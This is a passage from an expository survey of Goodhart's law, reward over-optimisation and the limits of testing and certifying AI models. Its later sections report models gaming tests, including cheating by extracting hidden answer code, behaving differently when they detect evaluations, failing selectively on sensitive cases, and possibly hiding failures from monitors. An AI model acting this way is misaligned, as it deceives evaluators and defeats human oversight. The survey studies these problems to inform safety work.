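where ξ is the proxy's error. A candidate can be an answer, a policy or a whole trained model. Optimisation means keeping only the candidates that score above a threshold, and stronger optimisation means a higher threshold.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose U and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variances. Because the two terms have the same distribution, a candidate with a proxy score U + ξ of 10 has an expected U of 5 and an expected error of 5. On average, developers get only half of the improvement they measure, but expected U keeps rising with the proxy. If the variances differ, U's expected share of the score is Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(ξ)).

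The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In the following example, U is standard normal and the error has variance 0.75 in both columns, so the proxy's correlation with U is 0.76 in both. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Share of candidates kept | Average U, normal error | Average U, heavy-tailed error |
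|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Top 1% | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.74 | 0.03 |

To score above 100, a candidate with U = 1 needs an error above 99, and one with U = −1 needs an error above 101. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the better candidate is only 6% more likely to score above 100. Under the normal distribution, it is more than 10^115 times as likely. When the error is heavy-tailed, selection therefore depends almost entirely on the error, and U has almost no effect.

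In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, expected U returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises. The proof requires that the error is independent of U and that U has a sufficiently lighter tail. They call this result catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising at all. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and U has no upper limit, expected U grows without limit as the threshold rises.

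An exponential error lies between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take U to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, expected U rises to 0.90 when only the top 10% are kept, and stays there under stricter selection. This happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the amount by which an error exceeds a threshold has the same distribution whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold further therefore makes every value of U rarer by the same factor, so expected U does not change.

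### Benign, weak and strong regimes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort such cases by the limit of expected U.

| Regime | Expected U under ever stronger selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Power laws for both, with a lighter tail for the error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation among top candidates fades to zero | Independent normal U and error |
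| Weak | Stays below some limit short of the maximum | U between 0 and 1, independent exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | A heavy-tailed error that is largest where U is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper uses some of these words differently. In it, "strong" means that the proxy and U are negatively correlated among the top candidates. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, expected U first rises, then falls back to its starting value of 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong, but it is weak under the later classification.

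The negative correlation arises because the larger a power-law error must be to pass a threshold, the more it tends to exceed the size required. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, a candidate that passes a threshold of 10 has an expected score of 16.7 if its U is 0 and 16 if its U is 1, because the candidate with the lower U needs a larger error to pass.

If the error is independent of U, selecting for a high proxy score cannot lower expected U. A candidate with higher U needs a smaller error to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as one with lower U. Heavy-tailed error can still remove all the benefit of optimisation.

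The proxy's ordinary correlation with U does not determine where the decline begins. For a U between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a share of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This threshold is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But when U also follows a power law, the decline can start much later. In their example, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of U's, and the harmful range begins only at about the top one in four million candidates.

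### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty instead of a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference policy. Answers that score above a million have a probability of 10^(−18). A new policy could give such answers once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only 0.0003 nats. If U is light-tailed, a divergence this small can barely change the average of U, so nearly all of the gain is error. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about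 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would be far more effective here than a KL penalty.

If the error ξ is light-tailed and independent of U, optimising the proxy M under a KL penalty also improves U. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β), which equals e^(U/β) × e^(ξ/β). Because ξ is independent of U, e^(ξ/β) does not affect the distribution of U, so U improves exactly as it would if developers optimised it directly with the same β. As β falls towards zero, expected U rises without limit if U has no upper bound.

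The heavy-tail theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve U. Bounding the reward would also prevent the failure, but it could distort the objective where extreme values matter, as with a trading system's profits and losses.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 text samples from a chatbot, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and found none that would make the failure practical. Using the best string 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings,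 and these models are small by current standards.

If reward models have light tails and independent errors, the theory predicts no over-optimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on U. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have them even if open models do not.

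### When errors depend on U

For jointly normal U and ξ, dependence changes the rate of improvement but not the regime, provided U has the larger variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that expected U is then about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × M,

where a and b are the variances of U and ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, U's share of the score is 67% if c = 0, 62% if c = 0.3 and 78% if c = −0.3.

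Light tails offer less protection when the dependence takes another form. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is standard normal, the proxy has a normal error when U is between −1 and 1, and it is exactly right otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of U. Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors, so expected U stays bounded instead of growing forever. (They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre candidates.)

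The outcome can be much worse if the largest errors occur where U is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected U falls to minus infinity, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every value of U and only its tail changes, getting slightly heavier as U falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which a lighter tail is more harmful. An error as large as x occurs almost only when U is around 1/x^(b−1), where a higher b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, expected U is roughly 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The shape of the error's tail is therefore not enough to predict the regime.

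This kind of dependence arises when a proxy leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, considers a world where people value several attributes but the proxy rewards only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could take resources from that attribute to raise the proxy further.

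For instance, suppose developers can divide 100 units of effort between an app's speed, s, and its privacy, p. The intended objective is U = ln s + ln p, but the proxy counts only speed. The app starts with 10 units of each and 80 units unused, so U is 4.6. An optimiser that puts the unused effort into speed raises U to 6.8. To raise the proxy further, it must move effort from privacy to speed. If privacy cannot fall below 1 unit, U ends at 4.6, where it began. If privacy can fall to 0.01, U ends at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, for any chosen level of U, optimisation ends below that level if the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough.

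In this example the proxy's error is −ln p, which is largest when privacy is worst. The theorem depends on competition for resources. If protecting privacy also made the app faster, optimising speed would not drive privacy to its minimum.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in an intermediate state or go on to its real goal. The proxy equals the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the agent must then spend about 100 steps elsewhere before it can try again, pursuing the goal yields about 10 per step, while waiting in the intermediate state yields 50. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never pursues the goal.

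El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar failure in a recommendation algorithm. Their proxy estimated users' satisfaction but underestimated how much past recommendations would shift users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

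### Stopping early

If U first rises and then falls, developers could try to stop before the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, gives a stopping rule based on geometry. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the corresponding rewards, so for each reward function there is a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward.

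At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Once some frequency reaches zero, it cannot fall further, so the path has to turn. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90°. For example, if θ is at most 30°, training should stop once the path has turned 60° away from the proxy's direction.

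The rule requires an upper limit on θ, though not the true reward itself, and developers cannot calculate this limit from the proxy alone. If they set it too low, the guarantee fails, and if they set it too high, training stops too soon. Computing the path exactly is also infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated the path. In their experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from declining, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

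### How much information a safe reward needs

Another approach is to ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to remain safe under full optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who chooses a proxy reward r̂ before an agent learns its environment. Rewards depend only on the final outcome, such as the whole future record of a computer system, and not on how the agent produced it. Once the agent knows the environment, it chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

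Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. A robot that acts without any knowledge will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function may rearrange the world into something people would hate. They place a safety threshold, V, between the values of these two outcomes and call performance below it catastrophic.

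Let b be the average true reward from optimising a random reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the attainability: the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this highest. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

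bits of information about r\*.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, and all outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, but the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome that r̂ ranks highest in that group. For a 50% chance of safety, r̂ must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. A random ranking would do so in 1% of them. Raising that share from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group, and because the groups share no outcomes, at least 2.3 million bits in total.

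The total is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs. It grows only slowly as b falls, because the bound depends on the logarithm of b. The following figures use V = 0.5 and p = one in a million.

| Baseline b | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10^(−100) | 21 megabytes |
| 2^(−1,000,000) | 62 gigabytes |
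| 2^(−16 trillion) | 1 million terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer may need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes, since most will turn out to be unattainable. But the bound is on the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in 100 is safe, finding one takes 6.6 bits, even if describing it would take a terabyte. Their figure of millions of terabytes therefore requires a baseline like the one in the last row. Such a baseline is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible string of sensor readings, since nearly all of these would be noise.

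The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one future is good gives no evidence about another that differs only in the timestamp of one log entry. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, replacing the attainability of a single outcome with that of its group. They argue that this substitution makes little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

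This does not follow when outcomes differ in details that the agent cannot control. Suppose the environment fixes 20 irrelevant bits in a log. Any exact log is then attainable in only about one environment in a million, but a group of logs defined without those bits may be attainable in all of them. With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on the attainability of the broad categories people care about, which Marklund and colleagues do not estimate. Even a low bound does not make a proxy safe, because the minimum information it gives may not be enough.

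Their final theorem is more encouraging. It shows that, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some level of optimisation do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the equally good uninformed policies differ in value in the true environment. In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple, η, of the true reward plus independent noise. When optimisation is very weak, expected true reward rises at η times the variance in true value among the baseline policies. If two such policies have values of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the reward rises by 0.001 per unit of optimisation pressure. The theorem does not identify the level of optimisation at which the benefit ends. It also does not cover designers who keep correcting the reward while the agent acts, a case that Marklund and colleagues recommend studying.

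### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues use the results on Goodhart regimes to argue for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They say that training never reaches the exact optimum of its objective and that no formal objective fully captures what developers intend. Since U cannot be written down, they argue, nobody can know the tails of the resulting error. They consider the strong regime, in which further optimisation eventually leads to an irreversible loss of control, a "plausible default". They conclude that developers should stop training early or restrict the model's capacity.

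A model can miss the exact optimum by only a small amount, as a spam filter does if its error rate is 0.1 percentage points above the best possible. The argument is incomplete without a reason why small errors would grow under optimisation, and the excess-risk decomposition does not provide one. Stopping training earlier or using a smaller model can even increase the optimisation or approximation error that Maier and colleagues start from.

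Not knowing the tails also doesn't show that the strong regime is the default. An unknown error could be light-tailed and independent of U, and then optimisation helps. The relative thickness of the tails, which Maier and colleagues treat as the main determinant of the regime, is not enough to settle it. An independent error cannot push expected U below its starting value, however heavy its tail, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's example shows that a lighter tail can be worse when the error depends on U. The omitted-attribute theorem is better support for their position that the strong regime is the default, because it explains why errors might be largest where U is low. But the theorem requires competition for resources and an omitted attribute that can fall very far.

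Their best reply is that the strong regime can matter even if it is unlikely. If developers cannot locate the breakpoint in advance and cannot undo a loss of control, they cannot find it by trial and error. If further optimisation would increase U by 1 unit and losing control would reduce it by 10,000, stopping is better whenever the probability of losing control is above about one in 10,000. No current theorem can rule out a probability that small. Good early results also give little reassurance. In the first table of this section, the two proxies have the same correlation with U and perform almost equally well at the top 10%, but at the top 1% one gives nearly three times as much U as the other.

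This is a good argument for caution where a failure would be irreversible, but it does not determine where to set the limit. If nobody can locate the breakpoint, nobody can be sure that a given limit is below it. Where failures are gradual and reversible, developers can also keep measuring U on a sample of the system's outputs and stop when it begins to fall. This works only if the tests measure U accurately and the decline is slow enough for them to detect.

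## What testing a finished model can certify

Testing a model on fresh cases can give developers a guarantee that needs no theory of the network, its training or its reward, because developers fix the model before they draw the cases. The guarantee holds only if the cases are drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use the model, and if the graders recognise failures.

### Clean trials and rare failures

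If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, developers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, since a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
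|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

For moderate failure rates, a fresh test needs far fewer judged outputs than a generalisation bound. The compression bound needed about 280 trillion to bring its margin down to 0.1%, whereas a fresh test needs 3,000, provided none of them fails. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the margin is 0.0003, compared with 0.014 from Hoeffding's inequality. But the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being certified. A rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials, and a person judging one answer a minute without a break would need almost six years to judge them all.

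The test also rejects many good models. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing 3 million trials. To have a 90% chance, a model must fail no more than about once in 28 million cases.

### Using the same test twice

The guarantee no longer holds if developers use the test to choose the model. Suppose they test 100 candidate models on the same 300 cases, and each model has a failure rate slightly above 1%. Each model has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases. If the models' failures are independent, the chance that at least one model passes them all is about 99%, and developers who release such a model will wrongly believe that its failure rate is below 1%.

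If the list of candidates was complete before the test, the correction requires relatively few extra trials. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 100 candidates raises the number of clean trials required from 300 to about 760. A million candidates would require about 1,700.

Test results are much harder to correct when developers study the failures and then change the model. For example, suppose a model fails on 30 of 3,000 test prompts, and developers add those 30 prompts to its training data with good answers. The new model may pass all 3,000 and still fail on 1% of new prompts. One solution is to draw new test prompts for every version. Another is to tell developers only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. When they build the tenth version, they have then learned from the test only that the first nine failed, so correcting for the number of attempts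 is enough.

### Choosing a model or threshold with a guarantee

Some methods make the test part of the algorithm. Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced Seldonian algorithms in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user defines an undesirable behaviour and sets the largest acceptable probability of returning a model that shows it. In one example, an insulin-dosing rule must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. The algorithm splits the data, using one part to find a candidate model and the other to test it statistically. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. The guarantee covers one run, so it no longer applies if the user keeps changing the settings and retesting on the same data until a candidate passes.

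*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a setting for how people use it. Suppose a filter gives each of a chatbot's draft answers a risk score and blocks answers above a threshold. Developers want at most 1% of prompts to end in a harmful answer, and they have 100 possible thresholds. For each threshold, they calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few harmful answers in the test data if the true rate were 1%. They accept the threshold if its p-value is at most 0.05/100. With 95% confidence, every accepted threshold meets the target, so developers may pick the one that blocks the fewest useful answers, even if they use the same data to find it.

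With this correction, a threshold needs at least 757 prompts to qualify, even if none leads to a harmful answer. Fixed sequence testing reduces this minimum to 299. Developers test the thresholds one at a time, from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first that fails. They can approve a threshold that is truly too risky only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%, so no correction is necessary. Developers must choose the order without looking at the test data.

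Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and others proposed in 2022, gives a weaker guarantee. It requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, and it limits the expected loss on the next case, averaged over the possible calibration samples. With 999 prompts and a target of 1%, developers add one hypothetical harmful answer to the count and require a total of at most 10 in 1,000, so they can accept up to nine harmful answers in the real sample. This works because the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 and has already been counted as harmful. A test at 95% confidence would allow at most four harmful answers in the same sample.

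These methods work for any model, however poorly it fits the data, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses. A useless model can therefore qualify, such as a filter that has a harm rate of zero because it blocks every answer. The methods also work for any data distribution, as long as it does not change after the test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

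In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test of practical size would miss. The same query can produce different answers, and only some of them may show a harmful behaviour. The probability that a query produces the behaviour is its elicitation probability, p, which developers can estimate even when it is very small.

The forecast relies on how p grows among the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues give each query the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. This pattern, called a Gumbel tail, is common for extreme values. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

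For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of about 10^(−9) and the worst of 1,000 has a p of about 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the assumption it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a p of about 10^(−4), the worst of a million about one in 60, and the worst of a billion about 30%. A developer who drew one answer for each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

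To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute this without generating many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% over all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

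These forecasts replace most of the trials with an assumption about the tail, so they are not certificates. A model that writes insecure code only after a trigger phrase would violate that assumption, since queries without the phrase could all have tiny elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to the model. They tested deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude.

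### Bounding the harm from a single action

All of these methods concern a rate over many cases. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking each action before an agent takes it. The system uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It updates a prior over these theories to a posterior as data arrive. Because the theories may give different probabilities of harm, the system uses the highest one given by any theory that is still plausible.

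If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability predicts harm with at least as high a probability as the true theory does. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate how many observations are needed, so nobody can tell from the theorem when the guarantee starts to hold.

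The second result allows the data to depend on the past, as an agent's do. If the true theory generates the observations, the reciprocal of its posterior does not increase on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is an upper limit on the true one.

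This requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, which is a much stronger condition than having some acceptable model in a class. Developers also need a lower bound on that prior to choose α. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and its prior is 2^(−1000), α must be around 10^(−302) or less at δ = 0.05. To exclude an equally long wrong theory, the data must then favour the true one by about 700 nats, which takes around 70,000 observations if each contributes 0.01 nats. No amount of data can exclude a wrong theory that makes the same predictions as the true one and differs only about harm, so the agent may have to avoid safe actions forever.

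Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence required an α below about 0.00005. The system rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1, explosions were frequent and the system usually underestimated the danger of the most harmful actions. Small risks also add up over a task. If an agent may take any action with a harm probability of up to 10%, it can have a 93% chance of causing harm within 25 actions.

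Another difficulty is that one theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the data record harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so the data cannot show which is right. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can then reject an action that would tamper with them. Bengio and colleagues list several other unsolved problems, including how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories. Developers would have to approximate the posteriors with a neural network, and the agent might learn to exploit that network's errors, as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

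### Failures that do not fall at random

UK AISI points out that learning theory usually guarantees success in a 1 − ε share of cases and treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. In the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model can choose which cases it fails on.

Suppose a coding agent makes a million changes, of which 1,000 affect access controls, and it fails on 0.1% of all changes. About one of the 1,000 sensitive changes will be faulty if the failures are spread at random, but all 1,000 could be faulty if the agent fails selectively on those changes. In general, a model that fails on a fraction ε of all cases can fail on up to ε/q of the cases in any group that makes up a share q of the total.

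Developers who know which changes are sensitive can test that group separately, as Aligned-PAC learning would. With 3,000 sensitive test cases and no failures, the failure rate within the group is below 0.1%. But failures could still be concentrated in a narrower group that nobody has thought to test. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect by itself. This helps against scattered failures, but not against a model that gives the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain input.

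Developers can also search for the worst case directly, for example by optimising prompts to make the model misbehave. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none certifies very little, because the search may not have covered the inputs that cause one. Jones and colleagues add that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use.

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. Bengio and colleagues summarise a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and others, which has three parts: a world model, a specification of which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. A complete proof that a car always brakes in time would cover every situation in the world model, however rare, so there would be no ε for the car to exploit. But the proof is only as good as the model and the specification.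 If the model leaves out ice or the specification leaves out cyclists, the proof does not cover them, whereas a road test might reveal the mistake by chance. UK AISI thinks full formal verification may be too hard to achieve, and aims for guarantees that hold once a training process has enough data, computing power and human input.

### Models that recognise tests

The sampling assumption fails if a model can tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in each. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. If it fails 1% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never otherwise, its failure rate is 0.2% in testing and 0.8% in use. The first transfer bound applies here with C = 4, because cases where the model does not suspect a test are four times as common in use as in testing. If a model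 recognises every test, there is no finite C, and even 3 million trials without a failure would certify nothing about its behaviour in use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the newest measurements. It compares how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. If this were the only relevant difference between the tests and the real tasks, C would be at most about 6.

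Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the tests than on the real tasks, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended most on what they took the test to be measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompts, telling the models that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but stating the right or the wrong objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real tasks only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

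Other evidence suggests the more worrying possibility, that models behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models an artificial task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the earlier Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it rarer.

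Models may suspect they are being tested more often than they say so in their written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes an analysis of the model's internal activity. The analysis found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, mostly without saying so. Researchers who count only stated suspicions can therefore underestimate C.

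More realistic tests should bring C closer to 1. OpenAI recommends tests that match real tasks in kind and length. It also found that doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, newer models more easily notice artificial details, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, even in tests built from real conversations. A model can also learn from training what a test looks like. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the rate at which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during later training, on tests that closely resembled some of its training tasks.

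### Disputed scores

Even a perfectly realistic test can certify only the rate of failures that its graders detect. If graders miss half of all failures at random, 3,000 trials with no detected failures show a failure rate below 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a dispute of this sort when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

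| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle which way of scoring the runs is right, because that depends on what the score is supposed to show. A model that breaks into its test environment has not done the task, but it has shown an ability that matters for safety. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

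METR was reassured that the cheating was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. If developers keep retraining a model until their monitors find nothing, passing the monitors becomes a proxy objective too, and a clean record no longer distinguishes a safe model from one that hides its failures.

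## When the target cannot be expressed as a number

METR got three different scores from the same test runs, depending on how it counted cheating. Sometimes there may be no right score. Maier and colleagues argue that no formal objective can perfectly capture what developers intend. Their claim could mean at least four things, each affecting a different step of a guarantee.

| Claim | Example | What fails |
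|---|---|---|
| U exists but costs too much to observe | Whether medical advice improved a patient's health ten years later | There are too few measured outcomes for a useful margin of error |
| U exists but the data cannot identify it | What a gambler who keeps losing money really wants | A model can fit unlimited data perfectly and still have the wrong objective |
| No single U exists | Three groups of users whose majority votes form a cycle | No policy counts as the best, so regret has no definition |
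| The concept is vague | Whether an advertisement is manipulative | Some cases have no definite loss, so neither does the average |

### Outcomes that are costly to observe

When expert judgments are expensive, we can collect fewer of them, which weakens a guarantee but does not invalidate it. If experts score only 400 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, their average score still estimates a fixed model's average U to within 0.07 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

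An automatic grader can make the estimate from those judgements more precise. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, developers average the grader's scores over a very large sample, then add the average difference between the experts' scores and the grader's on the 400 answers. The added difference corrects for any bias in the grader. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the experts' scores and 0.1 for the differences. The standard error then falls from 0.025 to about 0.005, which would otherwise take 10,000 expert judgements. But if developers optimise the model against the grader, the bias changes and the experts have to measure it again. The method also cannot help if the outcome appears only after ten years or an irreversible accident.

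### Values that behaviour cannot identify

Developers can try to infer what people want from what they do instead of asking them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Even if people were perfectly rational, several reward functions would fit the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices, though this is harmless because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

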